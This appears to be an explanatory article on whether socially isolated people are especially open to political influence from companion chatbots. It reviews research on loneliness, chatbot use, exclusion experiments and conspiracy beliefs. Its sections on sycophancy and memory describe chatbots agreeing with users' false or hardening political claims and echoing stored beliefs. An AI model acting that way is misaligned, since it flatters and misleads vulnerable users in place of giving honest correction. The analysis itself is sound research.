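# Political influence of companion chatbots on socially isolated users

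## The claim about isolated users and the terms it rests on

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, a partner or a confidant. Some companions have tens of millions of active users, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some of those users have few other people to talk to, and the political worry is that they may adopt views from the chatbot, or become more fixed in views they already held, more readily than people with busy social lives. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes the setting as a "closed loop", a long private exchange with nobody else present to object.

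Derek is a hypothetical 54-year-old delivery driver, divorced, who moved to his town two years ago. He rings his sister about once a month and exchanges a few words a day with people at the depot. Most evenings he spends about an hour talking to Josie, a character he set up in a companion app, usually about his back, his dog or football. One night he tells Josie that the council is going to house asylum seekers in a hotel near his flat, and that he thinks the council is hiding something. The app replies. Is Derek more likely to be influenced by that reply than a colleague who lives with family and belongs to a pub quiz team?

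### Isolated, lonely, living alone

Social isolation means having few social contacts, measured objectively by how many people someone knows and how often they are in touch. Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. Living alone is only a fact about a household. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) also distinguishes isolation from loneliness. But it defines isolation as an objective lack of "sufficient" connections, which requires a judgement about what is enough, so a simple count is safer.

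Derek lives alone and is isolated. Whether he is lonely depends on whether he has the contact he wants. Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* that the three conditions often overlap but none implies the others. A widow who lives alone may sing in a choir and see her grandchildren every Sunday. A married father of three may feel that nobody in the house knows him. Two brothers who share a farmhouse may see almost nobody else for months and like it that way, which makes them isolated but neither lonely nor living alone.

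Researchers measure loneliness by asking people how they feel. In *Typologies of loneliness, living alone and social isolation*, Smith and Victor (2018) used a common short scale that asks how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, or feel isolated. The last question uses the word "isolated" but still measures loneliness, because it asks about a feeling. To measure isolation, they used an index of five facts: whether the person lives alone, whether they take part in clubs or other activities, and whether they are in touch at least monthly with family, with other relatives and with friends. A widow who lives alone but sings in a choir would score a point on that index for living alone. Smith and Victor analysed living alone separately, but many researchers leave it in the index, so a study of "isolated people" may include a fair number who live alone but aren't isolated.

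The difference between loneliness and isolation matters for the political question because the two suggest different dangers. The lonely father has a wife who can tell him he is talking nonsense, while Derek has nobody who will do that this week. Evidence that lonely people are easy to persuade would not by itself be evidence about Derek.

### Companion chatbots and how they work

Some companies sell companionship as the product. Replika invites its users to choose a girlfriend, boyfriend, friend or mentor, or to let the relationship develop by itself. Nomi offers much the same, and on Character.AI people talk to invented characters. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built for any task, but people also use them as companions. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) describes people who confide in ChatGPT and people who use Replika as a writing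 assistant, and it treats companionship as a spectrum across both kinds of product. A person who starts by asking for help with spreadsheets can end up in a relationship they never set out to form, as Bengio and colleagues note. A chatbot therefore counts as a companion if it is built to be one or if a person uses it as one. Derek would still count as a companion chatbot user if he had his evening talks with ChatGPT.

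Three features of these systems bear on politics, and one is memory. A language model, the program that generates the chatbot's text, does not by itself carry anything over from one conversation to the next. Companies add memory by storing information about the user and putting the relevant parts into the text the model works from. ChatGPT at first saved a note mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 product announcement, describes the newer method, in which a background process draws on many past chats to write a running summary. A remark can therefore enter memory without anyone asking. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read and correct that summary, but it may leave out some of what the system draws on.

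A persona is the character that the model plays. It usually consists of written instructions and settings, some from the company and some from the user, which steer every reply. Nomi lets users write a backstory. Replika users choose personality traits and hobbies, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reports that the character's mood depends on what the user says, how often they chat and how many gifts they buy. eSafety also quotes Replika's marketing slogan, "Always on your side". Though not political, the slogan suggests that the character is likely to take the user's side in a conversation about the council.

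Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users because agreement pleases them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes one way it can arise. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training can teach the model to agree, even with false claims. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from this source. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, also examine automated graders that reward "supportive" answers and user profiles that the system gives the model.

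Bhattacharjee and colleagues usefully define sycophancy more narrowly than everyday usage does. They count only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreeing with someone who is right doesn't qualify. This definition is awkward to apply to political talk. If Derek claims that the council has signed a secret contract, and it has not, a reply that agrees with him is sycophantic. If he says that the country should take in fewer people, he is expressing a value, and there may be nothing to correct. The chatbot's agreement could still make him surer of his view, so a model could pass a strict test for sycophancy and have political influence.

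Memory and sycophancy can also combine. In ordinary sycophancy, the model agrees with a view the user has just stated. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbot memory, covers views the user stated long ago, which the system later retrieves for a new task. *PersistBench* (2026) calls one version "belief agreement": the user asks an open question, and the model answers in line with a strong belief stored in its memory. Derek might ask in June what is going on with the hotel, without giving an opinion, and get an answer shaped by what he said in March. The answer would look to him like independent confirmation.

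Time and familiarity may also produce attachment, an emotional bond that makes the chatbot's loss or disapproval painful. This is a broader idea than emotional dependence, which for Bengio and colleagues involves craving and an unhealthy pattern of submission. Derek could be attached to Josie and still be healthy. Much of the older research on such bonds concerns parasocial relationships, which are lasting one-sided bonds with media figures who do not know the person, such as a radio host or a soap star. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because the app stores details about Derek, such as his dog's name, and will ask him about the dog.

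### Four kinds of political influence

Political influence is any change in someone's political beliefs, attitudes or actions caused by conversations with the chatbot, whether or not anyone intended it. It can take at least four forms, any of which could affect Derek.

Persuasion moves a person's view towards the side being argued for. For example, a user named Derek opposes a rise in council tax, the chatbot explains what the money would pay for, and he comes to support it. Reinforcement strengthens a view the person already holds. If Derek suspects the council of hiding something and the chatbot tells him this is understandable every time he brings it up, he may eventually become certain.

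Radicalisation is the process of adopting extremist beliefs and sometimes coming to accept or use violence. Dukić and colleagues add an element between these two, in which people increasingly build their identity around the beliefs. For example, Derek might start to believe that the hotel is part of a plot against people like him, stop speaking to the colleagues who laugh at this, and begin to feel that someone should burn the hotel down.

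Withdrawal from politics is easier to overlook. Suppose Derek used to vote and occasionally attend residents' meetings. He now spends meeting nights with the app, which agrees that nothing ever changes, and he doesn't vote in May. His opinions may not have changed, so a survey of his attitudes could miss his withdrawal. Studies of the other forms of influence also need to measure attitudes and actions separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures both.

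Any of the four can occur with or without manipulation, which is influence that deceives a person or exploits a weakness instead of giving reasons. One can also make another harder to detect. If a chatbot agrees with everybody, users on the left may move further left and users on the right further right. The average view stays the same, and a researcher looking only for persuasion would conclude that nothing had happened.

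### The argument

The case for thinking that people like Derek are at particular risk has four premises.

1. Socially isolated people rely more on companion chatbots, and have fewer other voices in their lives.
2. Isolation makes people more open to influence.
3. Attachment to a source adds to that source's influence.
4. Conversations with companion chatbots carry political content, and that content pushes in some direction.

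The conclusion is that socially isolated users are especially open to political influence from companion chatbots.

None of this is outlandish, but each premise could be false, and most assume more than they seem to. The first contains two claims, and Derek might satisfy only one of them. He has few people who answer when he talks, but the radio in his van is on for eight hours a day and carries a lot of political talk.

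The premise that isolation makes people more open to influence concerns the person, whatever the source of the influence. It is somewhat plausible, since people who want company may go along with others to keep it. But isolation may also have the opposite effect. A man who has spent years alone may be set in his ways and suspicious of anyone who tries to change his mind, including a chatbot.

Attachment supports the conclusion only if isolated people become attached more often or more strongly than others. If everyone bonds with these products equally, attachment makes all users more open to influence, not isolated users in particular. People can also be fond of a companion without treating it as an authority on asylum policy, just as they can love relatives and ignore their politics.

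The requirement of political content deserves the most attention, because if Derek and the app only ever talk about the dog and the football, the influence will be zero even if everything else in the argument is true. The content does not have to come from a propagandist. "Some direction" includes the direction Derek already leaned, so a chatbot that merely agrees with him is enough.

### What "especially open" could mean

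The conclusion also has an ambiguity in it, because isolated users might be especially open in three ways.

Isolated users might have more exposure, meaning they meet political content in chatbot conversations more often. Someone who chats for ten hours a week has more chances to meet it than someone who chats for ten minutes, even if the two are equally hard to persuade. Or each exposure might have a larger effect, so that the same reply moves Derek further than it moves his colleague. Or there might be less correction afterwards. Dukić and colleagues use the term social moderation for the informal corrective influence of other people, through disagreement or social norms. Derek repeats the chatbot's claim to the chatbot, while his colleague repeats it to his wife, who tells him it is rubbish.

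Exposure, a larger effect per exposure, and missing correction each need different evidence. Records of what people discuss with chatbots would show exposure. Testing for a larger effect per exposure would require an experiment in which isolated and other people have the same conversation. Researchers would have to follow up with participants weeks later to detect missing correction. The remedies also differ, since limiting political talk does not address a lack of friends.

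A simple identity connects exposure to effect:

average effect = share of people reached × effect among those reached

This two-step account holds if and only if the chatbot changes nothing for the people it does not reach. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) divides persuasion in ordinary chatbot use into two such steps. First the conversation has to offer an opening for politics, and then the user's view has to change.

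Researchers usually state effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how far answers typically fall from the average. If people rate their support for the hotel plan from 0 to 100 and the SD is 25 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is 5 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a 5-point increase would move someone from the middle of the population past about 8 in every 100 people.

In an invented example, political conversations reach 10% of isolated users and move them by 0.2 SD, an average effect of 0.02 SD across the group. They reach 30% of other users and move them by 0.1 SD, an average of 0.03 SD. The isolated users who are reached move twice as much, but the chatbot has less influence on isolated users as a group because fewer of them talk politics with it. Anyone who says that isolated users are "more influenced" has to specify whether they mean the effect on users who are reached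 or the average across the group.

In this example isolation is a moderator, a trait on which the size of an effect depends. The term applies only to the effect among people the chatbot reaches, so it does not cover isolated people chatting more or having held different opinions to begin with.

The identity leaves out time. Suppose the same reply moves Derek and his colleague by 5 points each on a Monday night. A month later, Derek has kept 4 points of the change, while his colleague, after some arguments at home, has kept 1. A survey taken that Monday night, after the reply, would have shown the same effect on both.

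Averages are also a poor measure of radicalisation. If one user in a thousand moves by 2 SD and the rest do not move, the average effect is 0.002 SD, or a twentieth of a point on the hotel scale. An ordinary survey could not detect that, even if the one user had become very dangerous.

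## Who relies on companion chatbots, and what it does to loneliness

The first premise is that isolated people rely more on companion chatbots than other people do and hear from fewer other people. Surveys of chatbot use are the obvious place to start, but they mostly show who uses these products and for what, rather than how much those people rely on them.

### How many people use chatbots for company

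Estimates of how many people rely on chatbots for company depend heavily on how the question is worded. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 and over in autumn 2025. Its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of adults use AI tools and 12% of those users do so for conversation, or 6 to 7 in every 100 adults. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed more than 2,000 adults and found that one in three use AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to TechWorldBD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025).

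The institute's category was much wider. It included voice assistants such as Alexa, and someone who once asked ChatGPT how to cope with a difficult boss could reasonably say yes to "emotional support". Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports a similar figure, 31% of regular users, for a category that includes talking through problems and asking for help with decisions. For people like Derek, the more relevant figure is probably the one in 25 adults who told the AI Security Institute that they turn to AI for support or conversation every day.

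In a further Ofcom survey in August and September 2026, 64% of adults had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Eight in 10 UK children now use them too (Ofcom, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026), but few seem to be looking for a friend. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that among users aged 8 to 17, who could give more than one reason, 53% used chatbots for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

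Using AI for companionship is more common among slightly older people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% had used AI as a companion, as the journalist Matthew Gault reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). By comparison, 82% had used it to look things up and 68% to get advice. The Christian youth organisation Young Life found that more than a third of young people in 11 countries had an AI companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

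Gallup also found that about 93% of its respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI as a companion, about four in five companion users in the survey (26 out of 33) would still have such a friendship. This may not hold for divorced men in their fifties, but it is evidence against the idea that the typical user is a recluse.

Traffic figures suggest that most visits are also brief. UK users make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to companion platforms, according to *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), compared with about 67 million to Instagram in early 2025. But the average session worldwide lasts 3.5 minutes. A small group could still be staying for an hour every evening, as Derek does with Josie.

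### The reasons people give

Users cite curiosity and entertainment more often than loneliness as reasons for starting to use companion chatbots. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. About 31% of the reasons they gave for starting concerned curiosity about the technology, 26% entertainment and 12% companionship. Companionship made up 10% of their reasons for continuing.

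These answers may understate how many people come to see a chatbot as a companion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. When asked to choose one main purpose for using it, 11.8% chose companionship. But when asked to describe in their own words their relationship with the chatbot they used most, 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who had chosen another main purpose, 47% did so.

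Some of this will be play. A person who writes a romance with a fictional vampire may call it a boyfriend without feeling much for it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that role-play can look like companionship. Still, the gap between the two answers makes "I started for fun" weak evidence that someone doesn't now depend on the chatbot. Derek, for example, might well say he downloaded the app because he was bored.

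### Do isolated people lean on the chatbot more?

The same Character.AI survey offers the most direct test, because it measured the size of people's networks as well as their feelings. Zhang and colleagues asked how many relatives and how many friends each person felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. This counts only confidants, so somebody with a busy social life but no close friends would score low.

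People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose for using a chatbot. A network one standard deviation smaller was associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points, on a base of 12%. People with smaller networks were also more willing to confide in the chatbot, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Other measures in the study support the premise less. Network size had no detectable link with intensity of use, a score that combines time spent, number of chatbots used, emotional connection and how much chatbot use has become part of daily life. People with smaller networks were also more likely to describe their relationship with the chatbot as companionship, and this link was about as large as the one for main purpose, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 237 people who donated their chat logs, those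 with small networks had no larger share of companionship conversations than the others. This last result is weak evidence because the sample was small and donors chose which conversations to share.

Single people used the chatbots slightly less for companionship once the researchers took network size into account. They also used them less intensively. A study that used relationship status as a stand-in for isolation could therefore get the wrong answer.

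There is some evidence that isolated users turn to chatbots for company and tell them more, but no good evidence that they spend more time with them. Everyone in the sample had been using Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. The survey therefore cannot show whether isolated people are more likely to start using a companion chatbot, which might be the main difference between them and other people. Only 7% of participants were over 50.

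### Does companionship make people lonelier?

Users of companion chatbots tend to be lonelier than non-users. Gallup found this among the young people it surveyed, but its researchers said they could not tell why. Lonely people may choose companion chatbots (selection), or using the chatbots may make people lonelier (causation). The chatbots may also take up time that users would otherwise spend with other people.

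A companion chatbot can displace human contact without making the user feel worse. Suppose Derek stops ringing his sister because he has already told Josie, his chatbot, about his day. He might feel content, and a loneliness questionnaire would show no harm, or even an improvement. But he would have lost one of the few people who correct him when he is wrong, which matters more for political influence than his mood does.

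Surveys taken at a single moment can't separate these explanations, but they can show that loneliness doesn't simply rise with chatbot use. Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness among their 404 users. Frequency of use had no significant correlation with loneliness, and session length did not predict it directly. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), network size and problematic use helped predict it. Problematic use, which the researchers measured with a scale adapted from research on compulsive internet use, also appeared to link long sessions to loneliness.

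They then sorted the users into seven types with a clustering algorithm, which groups people whose answers are similar. They chose seven partly because that grouping was easiest to interpret, so users don't necessarily fall into seven natural types. The more useful finding is that people with similar habits could fare very differently. Some gained social confidence, while others seemed at risk of withdrawing further.

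Zhang and colleagues found a similar split by purpose. People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users with equally intensive use. More intensive use went with higher well-being among the other users, but not among companionship users (the coefficients of 0.30 for intensity and −0.31 for its combination with companionship nearly cancel). Companionship users who confided more in the chatbots reported lower well-being, while other users who confided more reported slightly higher well-being. This result held only for people's stated main purpose, and was not significant when the researchers classified companionship from people's own descriptions.

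In a Stanford study, people with small networks had lower well-being in general, but the gap between companionship users and others was about the same whether they had many confidants or few. A Bayesian comparison favoured the model in which the gap did not depend on network size by about 6.5 to 1. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Stanford HAI's news item about the research, links intense use among people with smaller networks to poor well-being. This may suggest that chatbots are worst for people with few friends, which the regressions do not support.

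For intensity of use, the results even point the other way. For people whose network was one standard deviation below average, each step up in intensity was associated with a rise of 0.36 in well-being, compared with 0.14 for people one standard deviation above. Zhang and colleagues report that having a large network was associated with a smaller gain in well-being among heavy users, and they suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit of human relationships. The data could also mean that chatbots do isolated people some good, or that isolated people who are already cheerful enjoy chatbots more.

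Selection alone could produce most of these patterns. A woman who has just lost her mother may feel miserable, turn to an app for company and confide in it. A survey that month would find high disclosure and low well-being even if the app were helping her. The researchers raise this possibility. Their well-being score also included questions about loneliness, social support and belonging, so it partly measured the lack of company that might have led people to use the chatbot.

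An experiment avoids the problem by deciding at random who gets the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed a 20-question loneliness scale and an 18-question social health scale four times. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

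That is good evidence against a large effect from light use. It is weaker evidence about small effects, because if the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison would often miss anything below roughly 0.4 SD, though repeated measurement helps. Derek also uses his companion for six times as long as the participants' ten minutes a day. And the participants started using Replika because researchers paid them to, so the study leaves out whatever makes people seek out a companion and keep returning to it.

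Guingrich and Graziano did find that, within the chatbot group, people who began with a stronger wish for company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their social lives. The researchers measured the size of these effects but not their direction, so a person who found the chatbot very helpful to family relationships would get the same score as one who found it very harmful. They also did not assign participants to see the chatbot as humanlike, so this finding is a correlation even though it comes from an experiment.

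Wanting company is also different from being isolated. Guingrich and Graziano cite earlier work in which chronically lonely people distrusted others and were less motivated to engage with them. Someone who has been alone for ten years may want a companion less than someone who moved to a new city last month.

Liu and colleagues cite several other studies, including 2024 work by De Freitas and colleagues, that found even short-term use reduces loneliness. This doesn't contradict the null result over three weeks, because a chat can cheer someone up for an evening without changing how lonely they are by the end of the month. In the Stanford news item, Yutong Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack".

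None of this shows whether companion chatbots displace human contact. Some Character.AI users told Zhang and colleagues that they had become more withdrawn, which justifies further study but doesn't show how common this is. Guingrich and Graziano's scales mainly measured how people felt about their social lives, not how many hours they spent with others. It also matters what the chatbot replaces. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely. If time with a chatbot replaces scrolling, the user may lose no human contact, though they may lose some exposure to strangers who disagree with them.

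### What the premise needs

Isolated users could be more likely than others to rely on a companion chatbot even if they were a small minority of its users. For example, a chatbot might have 1,000 users, of whom 100 are isolated. If 30 of the isolated users and 90 of the other 900 talk to it every night, isolated users are three times as likely to do so (30% against 10%), but they make up only a quarter of the nightly users.

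Socially isolated users do rely more on companion chatbots in these studies, but the difference is modest and has more to do with why they use them and how much they confide than with how much time they spend. The evidence that they hear fewer other voices is weaker, because none of these studies counted how often companion users hear someone disagree with them about politics. Network size is a poor substitute, since a man with nine close friends who all share his opinions may hear less dissent than Derek does from one argumentative sister.

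Users can also hear dissent from people they never meet. In Ofcom's 2025 survey, 85% of adults used mainstream media for news, but 21% said they always question its accuracy. A few of the people Ofcom interviewed at length had largely abandoned mainstream media for independent creators on YouTube. Ofcom did not break these figures down by how isolated respondents were. When Derek explains to Josie why the presenters on his van radio are wrong, the presenters cannot reply.

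## Whether isolation makes people easier to persuade

The second premise is that the same message, whatever its source, will change an isolated person's views more than those of someone with a busy social life. Most of the evidence on this is indirect. Psychologists have excluded people from a game for a few minutes and then observed whether they go along with others. Political scientists have compared the beliefs and votes of lonely people with those of everyone else.

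### Three possible mechanisms

The need to belong is the simplest reason to expect isolation to make people easier to persuade. Someone who lacks acceptance looks for people who might offer it, notices what they think, and agrees with them to reduce the risk of rejection. The agreement may be insincere at first, but a person who repeats a view aloud often enough may come to believe it. The views themselves hardly matter, so a lonely man would drift towards those of any group that seemed likely to accept him, whether a church, a rambling club or a party branch.

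The loss of social correction has its effect after a person has been persuaded. Derek may be no easier to persuade than his colleague, but he may believe a false claim for longer because nobody around him objects to it.

The search for meaning or control makes people open to particular messages. Loneliness is painful and often has no obvious cause. A story that blames somebody supplies a cause and can also protect a person's self-respect. In *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife*, Bierwiaczonek, Fluit and colleagues (2024) suggest that lonely people may prefer to see themselves as victims of a conspiracy than as failures, or may decide that they are alone because they understand things others don't. If this is right, lonely people should be more open than others to stories about plots, but not to arguments about everyday policy.

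### Experiments that exclude people

Many of the experiments use Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game. The participant believes the other two players are people, but a program controls both. "Included" participants receive about a third of the throws, while "excluded" participants get the ball once or twice at the start and then watch the other two throw it to each other. The experimenter describes the game as a warm-up for the imagination so that participants don't see it as a test they have failed.

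Being left out of Cyberball, a simple virtual ball-tossing game, upsets people. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants and found an average effect of more than 1.4 SD. This average covers reactions to exclusion in general, including how people feel, so it doesn't measure how much more readily they agree with others.

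In 2000, Williams, Cheung and Choi tested whether exclusion makes people more likely to agree with a group. *Ostracism*, a teaching guide by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, describes the experiment. After a game in which some participants were excluded, each participant joined what looked like a new group of six. They saw a simple shape and had to pick which of six complicated figures contained it. A rigged wheel ensured that the participant always answered last, and in three of the six rounds the other five all gave the same wrong answer. Excluded participants went along with the wrong answers more often than included participants did.

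One result fits poorly with the idea that excluded people conform because they need to belong. When participants learned that the other players in the ball game used the same type of computer as they did, which made those players members of their own group, exclusion did not significantly lower their sense of belonging. Excluded participants still conformed more.

In *Ostracism increases social susceptibility*, Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams (2008) had 65 American undergraduates play the game for about five minutes. Each student then sat in a waiting room beside an actor in a marching-band T-shirt, who asked for a pledge of money to the band. Excluded students pledged more than included ones (p = 0.013). The difference implied by the published statistics is roughly two thirds of an SD, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be below 0.2 or above 1. Among excluded students,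 58% pledged something, compared with 32% of included students, but this difference was not statistically significant.

*Forming a basis for acceptance* (DeWall, 2010) tested how exclusion affects attitudes, which are closer to political opinions than a pledge to a marching band is. DeWall told some participants that their personality type suggested a lonely future and had others recall a time when people had excluded them. Both methods made people more likely to form attitudes that matched the consensus of their peers or the views of someone they expected to talk to. The study also had a control group, which rules out the possibility that exclusion does nothing and acceptance makes people more independent. But the participants were forming new attitudes, which are probably easier to influence than attitudes people have held for years.

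Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on who is asking for agreement. *Does Social Exclusion Motivate Interpersonal Reconnection?* (Maner, DeWall and colleagues) reported six experiments in which the threat of exclusion made people keener to make new friends and gave them better impressions of strangers. *Ostracism Online* (Wolf, Levordashka and colleagues, 2015) found no effect on conformity when the group seeking agreement was the group that had excluded them. *The Echoes of Ostracism and Peer Opinion in Subjective Tasks* (Hall, Buck and Diel, 2025) found that exclusion on social media encouraged conformity only under certain conditions, and that conformity also depended on how important the task was.

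So excluded people seem to agree mainly with those who might still accept them. A companion chatbot usually offers acceptance whatever the user says. Derek can disagree with Josie about the hotel without losing her company, so he has much less reason to conform. The need to belong would matter more if the character's warmth depended on the user's behaviour, as eSafety reports that Replika's moods do.

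### What five minutes can say about ten years

Because the researchers decide at random who gets excluded, these experiments can show that exclusion causes people to conform, but not what happens when the exclusion continues. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (2024) reports that excluded participants still rated the experiment's impact on them as worse several hours after leaving the laboratory, even though the researchers had explained the trick. Several hours is still much less than ten years, and a student excluded for five minutes can go back to friends. Isolation can also happen without anyone excluding the person, as it did with the two brothers in the farmhouse.

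A bigger problem is that the effect may reverse with time. In the evolutionary theory of loneliness, a brief spell of loneliness works like hunger and prompts people to seek company. *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Guided and Unguided Internet-Based Self-help Intervention*, a plan for a trial of an online loneliness treatment, explains that in some people the loneliness persists, and they start to watch for threats and avoid others. If this is right, Cyberball tests people at the stage when they are most eager to please, and Derek may have left that stage years ago.

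### Why lonely people may be harder to persuade

Louise Hawkley and John Cacioppo set out the best-known version of this idea, which *Loneliness correlates and associations with health variables in the general population* quotes at length. In their account, people who feel isolated feel unsafe, so they scan, without meaning to, for signs of social threat. They then see more threat than others do, expect encounters to go badly and remember the ones that did. They become colder and other people respond in kind, which seems to confirm their expectations. Someone in this state should be hard to persuade, because a person who expects others to look down on him or use him has a reason to discount what they tell him.

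Some evidence supports the model. According to *Feelings of loneliness and isolation*, Cacioppo and colleagues found that people became more anxious, more afraid of others' judgement and colder towards others when they were made to feel lonely. The review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* describes lonely people as less trusting and more hostile in uncomfortable social situations, although they still want company.

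The evidence for the model's claim about vigilance is weaker. Four studies in *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information* (2025) found no sign that negative social information distracts lonely people more than others. *Investigating trajectories linking social cognitive capacity, bias, and social isolation* (2024) calls the support for such mechanisms limited and the results contradictory. Lonely people could still be distrustful without this attention bias, but the model explains their distrust less well than its popularity suggests.

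Bae (2025) tested this more directly in a large survey experiment, part of the dissertation *Three Essays on the Political Consequences of Loneliness*. Bae made some participants feel lonely and then measured their belief in false political claims. The lonely participants believed fewer false claims, whether the claims suited their own party or the other side, and this was clearest among people with weak party loyalties. Bae had predicted that they would believe more of the claims that suited their own party. Loneliness also made no difference to how well corrections persuaded people. Both results count against the premise that isolation makes people easier to persuade, at least for loneliness induced briefly in a survey.

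Distrust doesn't protect people from every message, however. If someone distrusts their local council, reading in an official leaflet that it has nothing to hide probably won't persuade them, but a claim that it is hiding something fits what they already suspect. Distrust could therefore make isolated people harder to persuade in general but more receptive to claims that confirm their suspicions.

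### Whether a chatbot escapes the distrust

Hawkley and Cacioppo describe lonely people's distrust as a fear of what other people will do to them. A chatbot can't gossip about Derek or stop returning his calls, so he might relax with Josie in a way he wouldn't with a neighbour, and that could make him easier to persuade. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) reviews theories in which an artificial agent persuades people more effectively when they trust and like it.

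The evidence that isolated people trust chatbots more is weak. The Character.AI users with smaller social networks were only slightly more willing to confide in the chatbot, and people can confide in a chatbot without believing what it says or taking its political advice.

People may also keep their social fears when they talk to a machine. Carter-Sowell and colleagues cite an experiment in which being left out of a cartoon ball-tossing game was just as distressing when participants attributed the exclusion to the computer as when they attributed it to other people. A companion chatbot can probably hurt its users too, for example by refusing a request or changing character after an update. A suspicious user may also distrust the company behind the chatbot. A good test would give lonely people and others the same political argument, either from a familiar chatbot or from a human stranger.

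### Loneliness and conspiracy beliefs

Surveys can follow people for much longer than experiments can. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues used data on 2,215 Norwegians who reported their loneliness five times between 1992, when they were about 15, and 2020. In 2020 they also answered questions about how much they tend to see conspiracies behind events.

People who had been one standard deviation (SD) lonelier as teenagers scored 0.11 SD higher on this conspiracist outlook in their forties. People whose loneliness rose one SD more steeply than average over the years scored 0.17 SD higher. If scores follow a bell curve, differences of these sizes would move someone in the middle past about 4 and 7 more people in every 100, respectively. The differences changed little when the researchers controlled for age, sex, parents' education and earlier political views. When they controlled for depression and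 anxiety, both differences were 0.11 SD.

This association holds over a long period, but it is small. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues had no measure of conspiracist thinking from 1992, so they couldn't tell whether loneliness came first. A teenager who constantly talks about secret plots may lose friends because of it. The researchers also mention paranoid tendencies and economic hardship, either of which could cause both loneliness and conspiracy beliefs.

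*Owners of a conspiratorial heart?* (Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues, 2025) followed about 1,600 people in Germany and 1,500 in Austria during the pandemic to test whether loneliness comes before conspiracy beliefs or after them. Lonelier people held stronger conspiracy beliefs on average, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.25. But the study found no evidence that a person's conspiracy beliefs rose after they became lonelier than usual. In Austria, the estimated effects of loneliness on later belief all lay between −0.05 and 0.04 SD, and beliefs didn't predict later loneliness either.

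This could be because some third factor makes people both lonely and conspiracist. It could also be that loneliness has an effect only when it lasts many years, since the Austrian study ran for less than two years and the German one for about seven months. Pandemic lockdowns made many people lonely who usually weren't, and they may have reacted differently from someone like Derek.

Experiments haven't settled whether isolation makes people easier to persuade. Bertlich and colleagues describe one in which recalling a lonely time made people feel lonelier but didn't increase their belief in conspiracy theories, and another in which excluding people did increase it. Exclusion gives people somebody to blame, which may be why it has more effect.

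### Populist votes and staying at home

Some writers argue that lonely voters are easily drawn to populist parties, which describe politics as a struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. Langenkamp and Bienstman (2022), in *Populism and Layers of Social Belonging*, tested this with four rounds of the European Social Survey, covering 25 countries between 2012 and 2018. They compared not voting (about 100,000 respondents) and voting for a populist party (about 96,000) with voting for a mainstream party. The figures below are in percentage points. The first three rows show the change for each standard deviation of weaker connection, and the last row shows the gap between non-members and members.

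| Measure of connection | Non-voting | Populist voting |
|---|---|---|
| Social activity compared with others of the same age | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| How often people meet friends, relatives or colleagues | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Number of people to discuss private matters with | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Membership of a union, association or religious community | +7.2 | +1.8 |

Weak social connection predicts not voting better than it predicts voting for populists. This difference nearly disappears for how often people meet others, the measure closest to social isolation. The estimates for that measure control for group membership and the other two measures. People who met others less often were also more likely to vote for left-wing populists, though weak connection was more consistently linked to voting for the populist right.

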